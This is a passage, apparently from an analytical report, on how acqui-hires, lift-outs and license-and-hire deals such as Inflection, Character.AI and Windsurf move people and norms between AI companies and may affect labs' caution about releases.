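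But the 737 sat too low to fit larger engines under its wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up. To compensate, engineers added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which broke a long-standing rule that critical systems need a backup. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

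Other pressures had little to do with McDonnell Douglas. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if regulators required simulator training for pilots, which gave Boeing's staff a reason to play down anything new about the plane. Stubblefield (2026), in *Boeing 737 Max*, emphasizes that under-resourced regulators tend to leave much of the oversight to the industry. Jim McNerney, the chief executive who chose to modify the 737, had come from 3M and General Electric, so even the financial culture brought into Boeing can't be attributed to the merger alone.

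These explanations are compatible. Competition explains why Boeing wanted a quick and cheap modification but not why nobody insisted on a second sensor, which a weaker caution norm could explain. Employees' messages suggest that they saw problems. Larcker and Tayan quote one employee who would not have put their family on the plane, and *Boeing's CEO Says Its Culture Will Fix Its Problems* (Catchpole, 2019) reports that members of Congress read out other internal messages at a hearing. If those messages are typical, individual engineers still cared about safety but no longer expected their doubts to stop anything, much as in Li and Van den Steen's model. The messages can't show when that expectation changed. Dating the change would require records of how often engineers held up a program before and after 1997, and nobody seems to have published any.

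The merger very probably changed Boeing's priorities and who had the authority to set them. It may have contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, but the evidence doesn't show that Boeing would have built a safer plane without the merger.

### A lab that absorbs thirty people

Boeing and McDonnell Douglas were both huge manufacturers with their own executives, factories and product lines. An acqui-hire of thirty people is too small to affect most of a lab of 5,000, so predictions about the whole firm, such as Van den Steen's on delegation and monitoring, should hardly apply. An acqui-hire is also unlikely to change the lab's ownership as much as the merger changed Boeing's. Grunberg said that Stonecipher and John McDonnell became the combined company's largest shareholders, whereas the owners of a small startup seldom get such a large stake in the lab that buys it.

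The laboratory results should transfer better, because they concern people who work together directly. If the thirty join a product group of sixty, they make up a third of the combined group, the same share as the newcomer in Weber and Camerer's merged firms. The two teams could plausibly misunderstand each other's shorthand, overestimate how easily they will combine, and blame each other. Misconduct could also spread, as Dimmock and colleagues found in merged branches. A serious clash also requires the thirty to stay together and remain at the lab, and many acquired teams don't do that.

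Stonecipher and a few colleagues could change Boeing's priorities because they held its top jobs. This kind of influence doesn't depend on the size of the acquired company, since a lab can give a top job to the founder of even a very small startup. Meta did something similar in 2025, when it put a newly hired founder in charge of its existing AI researchers.

Some of the friction may take little effort to prevent. Denison and colleagues cite a study of 50 mergers by Rikard Larsson and Michael Lubatkin, who recommended joint training, visits and retreats, along with enough freedom for employees to create a shared culture themselves. A consultant told Weber and Camerer that merged teams should start with a task that is new to both, so that neither can rely on its old shorthand. At a lab, that task could be writing the release checklist for the first product they build together. The teams would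 then find out early if they meant different things by "cleared", but if they disagreed about who has to prove that a model is safe, someone with authority over both would still have to decide.

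## Whether teams bought for their talent stay and blend in

An acquired team can teach its habits to a lab only if its members stay long enough, and employees who join through an acqui-hire often leave sooner than other recruits. The research covers technology companies in general and measures how long people stay, not how careful they are.

### How an acqui-hire works

In *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) gave the first formal description of these deals, drawing on interviews with entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers and buyers' representatives. They asked why a large company that wants a startup's engineers buys the startup, pays its investors and usually abandons the product, when it could offer the engineers jobs directly. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

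Their explanation is mostly social. *Buying Teams* (Sawicki, 2015) summarizes it as the fear that investors who feel cheated will refuse to fund the engineers' next company, give them poor references, or even stop inviting them to parties. The startup has often run out of alternatives too. *Attack of the acqui-hires* (Primack, 2012) reported that the great majority of these startups could not have raised another round, so a sale saved both founders and investors from an obvious failure.

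Buyers tend to set the price per engineer. In RealClearMarkets' *We're Here to 'Acqhire' Your Engineers* (2011), a Facebook executive put the price at "half a million to one million" dollars, which the company paid in stock. A legal guide on Mondaq gives a range of a few hundred thousand to two million dollars. According to Sawicki, the buyer divides the money into two pools, one for the engineers and one for the startup's shareholders. If a lab paid $8 million for eight engineers, $5 million might go to the engineers as future pay and $3 million to the shareholders, who may include some of the same engineers. The buyer still negotiates pay with each engineer separately.

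Much of the engineers' share comes as stock that vests, meaning that they receive it in stages and lose the rest if they leave. Vesting typically takes three or four years, often with nothing in the first 12 months. On a four-year schedule like this, an engineer with $600,000 of stock would get nothing by leaving after 11 months and $150,000 by leaving after 12. Cooley GO's *What to Know Before Acquihiring a Team* explains that buyers may also ask key people to earn again, by staying, the shares they receive for the startup itself. Someone in that position who resigns over a disagreement with a lab about safety could lose a lot of money.

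Calling the deal an acquisition also lets the buyer pay newcomers more than existing engineers without openly breaking its pay scales. Sawicki doubts this works for long, because the existing engineers will notice that the company has discarded the startup it supposedly bought. If they resent the newcomers, they will probably be less willing to show them how the lab does things.

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) offers a less friendly explanation, that the buyer wants to remove a competing employer. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $12 million to a lab and $10 million to a startup, and the engineer would give up $3 million to stay at the startup because of its mission. The lowest wage anyone can pay is $1 million. If the lab tries to hire the engineer directly, it can offer at most $12 million, and the startup can keep the engineer by paying slightly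 more than $9 million. The lab could instead buy the startup for $9 million, the profit its owners would make by refusing, and then pay the engineer $1 million. The lab gets $12 million of work for $10 million, and the engineer ends up far worse off.

The model assumes that once the startup is gone, no other employer will compete for the engineer. That seems unrealistic for AI researchers, whom several labs would like to hire. Even so, the model shows how a purchase can bring in people who would have refused an individual offer from the same lab. This matters for norms because those people are likely to be the ones who cared most about how their startup worked.

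### How soon acquired staff leave

In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) tested whether this lack of choice makes people leave. Using US Census records, Kim compared workers who joined a company through an acquisition with the same company's regular hires from that year. The sample covered 3,700 high-tech startups, all less than ten years old, sold between 1990 and 2011. It excluded founders and the earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale. Kim matched the acquired workers with regular hires who had worked before and were of the same gender and similar age and earnings.

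In the first year after the acquisition, 34 percent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. The gap narrowed later, and over three years acquired workers were about 15 percent more likely to have left. Kim's explanation is that people who apply for a job have already considered whether the company suits them, while acquired workers find out after they arrive.

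To check this, Kim measured how much a startup differed from its buyer by looking at where people who left each company before the deal went next. If most of them had gone to other startups, the company probably attracted people who liked startups. Kim counted a mismatch whenever a worker's old employer scored higher on this measure than the new one. Acquired workers with a mismatch were considerably more likely to leave than those without one. Regular hires had mismatches about as often, but the mismatches barely affected whether they stayed. This is good evidence for Kim's explanation, because a general dislike of large companies should have affected both groups.

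The records don't distinguish people who quit from people the buyer fired. To reduce this problem, Kim counted only workers who had stayed with the buyer for at least two quarters. Those who then left were about as likely to become unemployed as regular hires who left. Departures were also no higher when the startup had patents, as they might have been if buyers wanted only the technology and dismissed the staff.

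A bigger problem is that many of these deals were probably not acqui-hires, since the sample includes about 62 acquired workers per startup. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite an earlier study by Aaron Chatterji and Arun Patro of 98 technology acqui-hires. Those deals involved about six workers each, and 90 percent of the workers stayed for more than a year. Small teams bought for their talent may therefore stay longer than the workers in Kim's sample, at least until their first stock vests.

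*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) used more than 30 million résumés to make a similar comparison for venture-backed startups. Acquired staff again left sooner. According to Bar-Isaac and colleagues, they stayed for an average of 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for comparable direct hires. The difference was greatest among senior people and those with advanced degrees, the people an AI lab is likely to want. Kim also found that the highest-paid acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year, possibly because they were waiting to receive their stock.

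In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart attributes departures to both a poor match and money, since a payout from the sale makes it easier to leave. Kim thinks money matters less for ordinary employees because founders receive most of the gains. The reason for leaving matters for caution because someone who leaves over a mismatch may well have disagreed with the lab's norms, while someone who leaves because they can afford to might have agreed with them completely.

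If mismatch is the main reason people leave early, their departures should make an acquired team more like its buyer, much as they did in Harrison and Carroll's simulated firm. One former startup employee told Kim that a large buyer's rules took months to learn and that big companies put "minimizing mistakes" first, while small ones "swing for the fences". Losing such people early would help a cautious buyer keep its norms, but a hasty lab that bought a careful startup would lose the startup's careful people.

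But 1.75 years is a long time at a fast-growing lab. Someone who joined Anthropic through an acquisition at the end of 2024 and stayed the average time would have been there longer than at least four-fifths of the staff by the time they left. New recruits might have treated that person as a veteran and asked them how the lab usually handles an unfinished test.

### Keeping the team together or splitting it up

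After buying a startup, a company has to decide whether to leave the team alone or absorb it. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for Innovation*, describe this as a dilemma between coordination and autonomy. A large company needs to integrate the startup to combine its technology with their own, but this can disrupt the work that made the startup worth buying. They argue that the better choice depends on how far the startup's technology has developed.

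According to a summary by Penn State's Smeal business school, immediate integration reduces the startup's innovation at first but improves it in the long run. The summary recommends against integrating gradually. If the buyer leaves a team alone at first, it should avoid integrating the team during its most exploratory work. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009) write that integration may be necessary for coordination, even though buyers often find that it destroys the abilities they paid for.

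This research measures innovation, but the choice between keeping an acquired team together and splitting it up should also affect caution. For example, twelve engineers who are used to releasing software as soon as it passes automated tests might join a lab that also requires a named reviewer's approval. If the lab keeps them together under their founder, they can continue much as before unless somebody outside the team enforces the rule. If the lab instead places each of them in a different group of ten people who already wait for the reviewer, they may give up the old habit even if they still privately prefer it.

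Splitting up the team also limits its influence on the lab. Each engineer is one person in eleven, or 9 percent of the group, and would have to persuade the others alone. If all twelve joined one group of thirty, they would make up 29 percent of the combined group. That is above the share at which committed minorities changed a convention in the experiment by Centola and colleagues, although that threshold may not apply to a workplace.

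Karim, Özdemir and Boyacıoğlu (2023), in *Acqui-hires*, found that when a startup had disruptive know-how, buyers tended to put the whole team into an existing business unit and give its founder a high-status position. They tended to disperse other teams. Bar-Isaac and colleagues report that this research found more than 20 percent of acqui-hired teams were broken up. The teams that differ most from the buyer may therefore be the most likely to stay together under a powerful leader. Founders also tended to leave early when the arrangement didn't suit the team's know-how, for example when the buyer split up a team with disruptive know-how.

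*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of Kim's research, found that the gap in departures between acquired workers and regular hires was smaller when the founders remained, when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit, and among workers who had been at the startup longer. All three conditions should also help a team preserve its old norms. A lab that wants to keep the people may therefore have to accept more of their habits, because dispersing the team to change those habits risks losing them.

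The founder seems especially important to keeping a team together. Kim and Kim, in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, examined startups whose founders had died prematurely, since such deaths are unlikely to result from trouble at the company. Staff turnover rose significantly after founders departed, particularly at older and larger startups. If acquired teams behave similarly, a founder who quits a lab may prompt teammates to leave who would otherwise have stayed.

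In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes tools for testing product changes on some users before releasing them to everyone. OpenAI said that the business would keep operating independently in Seattle, but that its founder, Vijaye Raji, would become chief technology officer of OpenAI's applications division. Raji could therefore influence how OpenAI builds and releases products even if Statsig's other employees rarely met anyone from the rest of the lab. The appointment alone doesn't show whether any release became more or less cautious.

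In August 2025, Anthropic hired the three founders of Humanloop and about a dozen of their staff without buying the startup's assets, which was closer to a lift-out. Humanloop had made tools for evaluating and monitoring language models, so its staff might have brought useful habits of checking how models behave. But evaluating a model for a business customer is different from deciding whether it is too dangerous to release, so we can't infer their views on release decisions from that experience.

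### People who move together, and people who come back

Research on lift-outs suggests that moving with colleagues can help people work as well in a new firm as they did in the old one. Boris Groysberg, a professor at Harvard Business School, and colleagues studied star stock analysts who changed employers. Their performance generally fell, most sharply among those who moved alone or joined a less capable firm. Some of the analysts' apparent individual talent evidently depended on the people and resources around them.

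Caution may depend on colleagues in a similar way. A safety reviewer whose objections used to delay launches might have relied on a tester who produced results quickly and a manager who took the objections seriously. A reviewer who joins another lab alone will still have the same concerns but may lack the support needed to act on them. If the whole team moves, it could bring both the concerns and that support. A team that had become very good at releasing products quickly could likewise bring that ability with it.

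In January 2026, OpenAI carried out a lift-out of people who already knew the company. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all former OpenAI employees, left Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, to return to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Reports the next day said another researcher, Lia Guy, was also going to OpenAI.

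Unlike most acquired workers, these people had chosen their new employer and knew what it was like. Kim's theory would predict fewer early departures, and they should have needed less time to learn OpenAI's routines. But OpenAI had hired many people while they were away, and those newer colleagues might not have known some of the routines that the returning employees remembered. The returning employees might have brought back an older OpenAI norm, changed by their time at a startup, rather than fitting into the current one.

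The three researchers' place in the company may matter more than their memories. Zoph was to report to Simo, on the product side of OpenAI, rather than to the head of research. Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, so they kept a manager from their own group. Kahn and Goldman suggest that the three may have wanted to work more on products. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with money, but also mentioned earlier frustration there over the direction of its products. None of these reasons concerns caution, and it is unknown how the three researchers' return affected OpenAI's willingness to delay a release.

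## License-and-hire deals and the two teams they create

In a lift-out like OpenAI's in January 2026, a company hires people from a startup without paying the startup. Since 2024, several of the largest technology companies have used license-and-hire deals, in which they pay the startup but split its team. Part of the team joins the large firm, and the rest stays at the startup under a new chief executive.

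### How the people and the money move

Hutchinson (2026), in the Harvard Business Law Review article *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls this a "pracquisition", because it is practically an acquisition. Such a deal usually has four parts:

1. The large firm chooses the people it wants, typically the founders and the best engineers, and they leave the startup to join it.
2. The large firm pays the startup a fee to use its technology. The license is often non-exclusive, so in theory the startup can sell the same rights to others.
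3. The startup passes much of the fee to its investors, who may agree not to sue.
4. Everyone else stays at the startup, which carries on with new leaders.

Control of the startup never changes hands, so the deal is not legally an acquisition. American law makes companies report large acquisitions to the antitrust authorities and wait for a review. Hutchinson cites research showing that significant merger investigations now last nearly a year on average. She illustrates the risk with the publisher Penguin Random House, which agreed to buy Simon & Schuster in 2020 and owed a $200 million breakup fee after a court blocked the purchase almost two years later. A firm that only licenses and hires can put its new engineers to work as soon as everyone signs. Tech Brew's *Windsurf drama shows how poaching is a new norm for AI deals* suggests that this speed is why the deals outlasted the Biden administration,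 whose strict antitrust enforcement had first made them attractive.

The speed of license-and-hire deals may also affect caution, because each side has almost no time to learn how the other tests and releases its products, compared with months during a slow acquisition.

According to Hutchinson, a large firm that mainly wants a startup's people still pays a license fee to buy off investors, who might otherwise accuse the founders and the board of failing in their legal duties. Staff who worked on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article Hutchinson quotes, that they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from the chatbot startup Character.AI. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, another chatbot startup, it paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for a waiver of legal rights related to the mass hiring.

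Hutchinson also cites an estimate that Inflection's early investors got back 1.5 times the $225 million they put in, and later investors 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. That totals almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. Either Inflection also returned a lot of unspent money or the estimate is wrong.

Ordinary employees who stay behind usually do worst. Suppose investors have put $200 million into a startup, and an engineer there owns 0.1 percent of the shares. If a large firm bought the company for $500 million and paid every shareholder the same price per share, the engineer would get $500,000. If the firm instead paid $200 million for a license and $300 million to the 20 people it hired, the engineer would get $200,000, even if the startup distributed the whole license fee to shareholders in proportion to their shares. If the investors insisted on recovering their $200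 million first, as venture capital contracts commonly allow in a sale, the engineer would get nothing.

The Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries in 2024 into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, but Hutchinson writes that both appear to have stalled since the change of administration. In March 2026, Siegel Singh reported in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit* that the commission had recently announced an investigation of license-and-hire deals. The commission doesn't seem to have published any findings.

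### Six deals compared

The table covers five well-known deals and the largest one since, in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a maker of AI chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a Groq investor for the price of the Nvidia deal. *Amazon Onboards Adept* gives the figure for Adept's staff, and *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the sum for the data company Scale AI. The least reliable entries are the 70 percent figure for Inflection, the number of people who left the coding startup Windsurf, and the fee for Adept. All three come from *The Acqui-Hire Map* (Fast AI Startup Jobs, 2026), a job site's compilation of press reports.

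| Deal | Date | Sum | Staff who moved | Leader's new post | Where the leader is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Between 70 percent and almost all | Mustafa Suleyman, head of consumer AI | Still at Microsoft, in charge of developing its models |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed; perhaps $25 million for the license | About two-thirds | David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI Lab | Left in February 2026 for a new project |
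| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team | Noam Shazeer, a technical lead for Gemini | Left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company | Share not public | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Still in that post |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About 40 of 250, or 16 percent | Varun Mohan, at Google DeepMind | Still there in April 2026 |
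| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive, president and other key staff | Jonathan Ross, at Nvidia | No recent report |

Hutchinson writes that Adept's investors recovered the $414 million they had invested, but a $25 million license fee could not have covered that, so these figures are uncertain. The Scale AI deal differs in form because Meta bought a large stake. That stake carries no votes, and Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, according to People Matters. Hutchinson considers this version friendlier to investors because Meta now shares their interest in Scale's success.

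Of the three leaders who moved in 2024, only Suleyman is still at the company he joined. Luan stayed at Amazon for about 20 months and Shazeer at Google for about 22, close to the average tenure that Ng and Stuart found for acquired staff. Three people are too few to establish a departure rate, and Wang and Mohan had not been in their jobs that long by the end of 2026.

### The team inside the large firm

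Microsoft gave Suleyman much more authority than most newcomers get. *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* (Bass, 2024) reported that the company put him in charge of its whole consumer AI business. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), chief executive Satya Nadella presented the appointment to employees as a way to "boldly innovate" and build products that people love. But Suleyman was also the DeepMind founder who had pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, so if leaders bring their concerns with them, this deal should have made Microsoft more careful.

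Suleyman's public statements fit that expectation. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes his new team for building very advanced AI, which he wanted to serve humanity. In September 2026 he issued a code of conduct for Microsoft's models that sets out a chain of command and a list of constraints. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he also urged the leading labs to disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are. He is only a partial ally of the most worried researchers, since he dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction as "not really a helpful frame".

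*Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) contrasts Suleyman's warning that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability with Microsoft's continued race to the frontier and its rollout of AI agents in Windows. Suleyman may have slowed or narrowed some of this work in private, but there is no public example of a changed decision comparable to Anthropic's delay of Claude.

Suleyman's authority also shifted in a 2026 reorganization. He said the new structure would let him focus all his energy on superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot leadership shake‑up signals a major shift*. That probably gave him more say over how Microsoft trains its models and less over when it releases consumer products. By August, Foley (2026) was describing another recruit, Ali Farhadi, as the leader of the Superintelligence team in *Microsoft 2.5*. Inflection's staff had been at Microsoft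 for little more than two years and were already working alongside a newer group of recruits.

Adept's leaders had less authority and left sooner. At Amazon, Luan ran a small research lab that made Nova Act, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Adept had been building something similar, so the team could have kept many of its old routines. In late 2025 Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years, took over the larger organization that included the lab, and Luan announced his departure a few months later. GeekWire found that by then four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon were gone. One had left after four months for the data company Databricks, and two had left after about a year and now worked at Meta.

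Luan wrote in his farewell post that, with AGI so close, he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities. The post did not suggest a dispute about caution. Few of the founders remained at Amazon to pass on whatever norms they had brought, although another former Adept employee still led research on training the agents. The departures also spread Adept's people across other companies, where each had to adapt mostly alone.

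The Windsurf team seems to have stayed closer to its old work. Google told Fortune (2025) that it wanted the recruits for "agentic coding", in which AI agents write and test software with little human help. Nine months later, Mohan was building such a tool at DeepMind with a colleague, Kevin Hou. In Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), Hou warned programmers that "if you're typing, you will get left behind", though this view has little direct bearing on safety tests. The recruits still do much the same work as before, as did the insurance adjusters who kept their old habits, so their team is a likely place to find Windsurf's release habits inside Google.

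Which employees move can change a norm. Google hired Windsurf's two founders and selected research and development staff, while most employees stayed to work on tools for businesses, according to Board Stewardship's *Windsurf Co-Founders Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen & Team To Join Google DeepMind*. It also hired Character.AI's founders and members of their research team, as Ynetnews reported in *Google’s Israeli AI star leaves Gemini team for rival OpenAI*. A large firm that wants model builders has little reason to hire the people who answer complaints, moderate content or deal with regulators. If those people had slowed the builders down, the builders would arrive at the lab without that restraint. None of the published accounts describes the recruits' jobs in enough detail to check this.

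### Noam Shazeer and the rewards for caution

Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, who had reportedly left because Google would not release his work. According to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, he had worked on a chatbot called Meena, which Google decided not to make public. In 2021 he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, left to found Character.AI. A *Wall Street Journal* headline that Hutchinson cites calls him an "AI Genius Who Quit in Frustration".

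The sequence of events is well supported. Quartz (2026) also reports that Shazeer left with De Freitas in 2021 and returned in August 2024 through the $2.7 billion deal. Google then made him a technical lead for Gemini, its main family of models. His motive for leaving is less certain, because the evidence for it is press accounts of one person's resignation. Google's motive for holding Meena back is even less certain. It may have feared that the chatbot would harm users, embarrass the company or draw people away from its search engine, and only the fear of harming users is caution about other people's safety.

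Taken at face value, the story would discourage anyone at Google who favored caution. Employees who accepted the decision about Meena kept their jobs and salaries, while Shazeer, who apparently did not, reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion from the 2024 deal and came back to help run the company's most important AI project. A researcher whose own release had just been delayed could reasonably conclude that they might earn more by leaving than by waiting.

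But Shazeer's stake in Character.AI is a simpler explanation for the size of the payment. NDTV puts the stake at an estimated 30 to 40 percent, which would be $810 million to $1.08 billion of the $2.7 billion. He earned roughly what the owner of such a stake would expect, whatever his reason for leaving Google. Google also had reasons unrelated to Meena to want him, since he had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. By 2024 Google had its own public chatbots, so the old disagreement was largely over.

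The case suggests that opposing a cautious decision did no lasting damage to his career at Google. The same may be true of many disagreements with a talented researcher, including those in which the researcher is the cautious one. A fairer test would be whether a lab later paid to bring back someone of similar standing who had left because it released too much, but the public record of these deals contains no such person.

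Shazeer did not stay at Google for long. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) reported in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. According to Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026), he was to study methods of building models there. Shazeer called the decision difficult and praised his colleagues at Google. Neither report connects the move to caution.

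### The companies left behind

Character.AI is the only one of the remaining companies with a well-documented safety problem, and the problem came from the founders' own product. A 14-year-old user died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to one of the company's chatbots, six months before Shazeer and De Freitas left. Fast AI Startup Jobs asks who takes responsibility for a product's safety once the founders leave, and calls the link between the Google deal and Character.AI's safety problem "direct", but the dates don't support this link.

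The company became stricter after its founders left. Under pressure from regulators, it closed open-ended chat to users under 18. By then it had a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who had come from Meta. Lawsuits and regulatory pressure are probably enough to explain the change, and the founders might have done the same had they stayed.

*Fast AI Startup Jobs* also argues that these deals let the larger firm avoid liability for the startup's product. Google did not avoid it completely, since it joined Character.AI in agreeing to settle a wrongful-death lawsuit in January 2026. A narrower and more convincing argument is that the deals separate a product from the researchers who understand it best. When Character.AI had to redesign its chatbots for teenagers, those researchers were working on Gemini.

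In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The plan collapsed, partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. On July 11, Windsurf's staff learned that their chief executive was going to Google instead. *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the Google deal left out about 250 employees, though other accounts imply a slightly lower number. On July 14, Cognition, a rival maker of AI coding agents, bought what remained of Windsurf. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that all the employees received shares and that the company let their shares vest sooner.

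These people then became newcomers too, through an ordinary acquisition. Within a few days, one startup's founders and some of its engineers had gone to Google DeepMind and nearly everyone else to Cognition. Neither group had applied for its new jobs in the usual way. Kim's research would predict more early departures among the second group, which had even less say in where it went.

Scale AI lost major customers after its deal with Meta. Scale prepares the labeled data that AI developers use to train their models, so its clients had to trust it with details of their work. Siegel Singh writes that Google, previously Scale's largest client, and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared that confidential information would reach Meta. In July 2025, about a month after Meta announced the deal, Scale laid off about 200 people. The lost contracts may have contributed, but it's impossible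 to tell how much from the timing alone. Nobody seems to have reported whether the layoffs affected safety work.

The other remaining companies have fared very differently. Inflection had 12 employees after the deal, according to Fast AI Startup Jobs, and began selling to businesses. AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024) reported at the time that Adept had about 20, but LinkedIn later showed only four. Groq could still attract investors. Vested Finance's *Nvidia Is Buying AI Without Buying the Companies* cites reports that it raised about $1 billion in 2026, although its value of $3.5 billion that August was roughly half its value before the Nvidia deal.

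A company of four or twelve people probably has no separate safety staff. The effect on the public depends on whether the company still has users, so Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users at the end of 2025, matters more than Adept.

### Do the deals make teams more mercenary?

Many people in the startup business believe these deals break a promise. Employees accept lower pay and more risk at a startup partly because they expect to share in any sale, and they lose that expectation when a founder leaves without them. The investor Daniel Dart told Garfinkle, "If that social compact fails, the whole system fails." Spenser Skates, who runs the software company Amplitude, compared the Windsurf founders' exit to a captain abandoning a sinking ship and advised job applicants to ask founders directly whether they plan to leave.

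Siegel Singh goes further and expects talented people to choose safer jobs at large companies instead. If so, more of them would join the big labs as individual hires, and they would pay more attention to salary. Henry Shi, a co-founder of Super.com, was less sure that much would change, because early employees may have little bargaining power. Rudy Torrijos of the data firm PitchBook told Tech Brew that cases like Windsurf would probably be rare.

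These are all opinions or predictions, most of them from the weeks after the Windsurf deal. Investors also have a stake, since they earn less from a license than from a full sale. The documented effects are narrower. Fast AI Startup Jobs reports that about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to the 40 or so people it hired from Windsurf, and that employees who had joined in the previous year got nothing from that deal. Scale laid people off and lost customers. Several of the leaders moved on within two years. None of this measures whether startup employees trust their founders less or care more about money than before.

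Founders' behavior is better evidence of a change since Coyle and Polsky's 2013 study. The license fee shows that founders still need to satisfy investors, as they did then. But the penalty for leaving most of the staff behind no longer seems large enough to stop them. The anger over Windsurf suggests that many people still hold the old norm against doing this. That anger may also have helped the remaining employees get better terms from Cognition, though no one has shown that it did.

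It is also unclear whether mercenary teams would be less careful. An engineer who is there for the money might not risk a bonus by asking for another week of tests. But that engineer may also be less devoted to a founder's vision, and devotion can make people hurry too. Researchers could first test whether trust has fallen by comparing job offers at AI startups before and after July 2025 with offers at startups in fields where these deals are rare. If it has, AI recruits should have started to demand more salary and less stock, and to leave sooner.

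Investors may change the deals before anyone collects that evidence. Hutchinson suggests contracts that would let investors veto a deal, force an auction of the company, or take a share of a founder's future earnings. Torrijos expects boards to make it harder for chief executives to leave abruptly. Labs might then go back to buying whole companies, as when SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A lab that buys a whole company also takes on the staff who handle the company's customers and complaints, and has to decide how much say to give them.

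## Meta veterans arriving at OpenAI and early safety staff leaving

Most of OpenAI's former Meta employees seem to have come through ordinary job offers rather than deals for startups. Over the same years, many of the people at OpenAI who worried most about advanced AI resigned. The dates don't fit well with the idea that the Meta recruits drove out the cautious researchers, though the arrivals and departures may still have reinforced each other.

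### How departures change a workforce

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that a company's character comes from the people in it, who grow more alike over time. People apply to companies that seem to suit them (attraction), companies hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and employees who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). According to this theory, founders have a lasting influence because they start the cycle.

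The departure of cautious employees can change a lab's norms as much as hiring does. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 employees would delay a launch over an unfinished safety test. If 15 of them leave, their share falls to 15 in 85, or 18 percent. Hiring alone would lower the share that far only if the lab added 70 people, none of whom would ask for a delay. In a launch meeting of five people picked at random, the chance that at least one would object falls from 84 to 63 percent after the 15 departures. The effect may be larger if those who left were senior or remembered why the lab had once delayed a launch.

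Researchers have mostly tested Schneider's theory on personality. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations and found that managers within an organization were relatively alike. The evidence about departures is weaker. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between how similar people's personalities were and who left. A later paper, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, tracked employees of a manufacturer, a bank and a drug company in South Korea, according to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*. It found that selection did the most to make each company's employees alike.

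If the same is true of beliefs about risk, OpenAI's hires mattered more than its departures. But personality is a poor substitute for views about AI, because few people resign over having more outgoing colleagues, while several OpenAI researchers have publicly linked their resignations to the company's priorities.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied a situation closer to OpenAI's. They asked founders of young Silicon Valley technology firms what employment model they had started with, and current chief executives what model they used now. They classified the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work. In their "star" model, a firm attracts elite people with interesting work, hires them for their potential and trusts their professional judgment. The model was common among firms in medical technology and research,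 and early OpenAI seems to have resembled it.

Among 101 firms with usable figures, turnover was higher at those that had changed their model. The extra departures seemed concentrated among the longest-serving employees, which Baron and colleagues attribute to "old guard disenchantment". They had also considered that recent recruits might leave instead, because the firm no longer matched its reputation. The average firm lost 13 percent of its staff a year. At that rate, 57 percent of an original group would remain after four years, compared with just under 30 percent at 26 percent a year.

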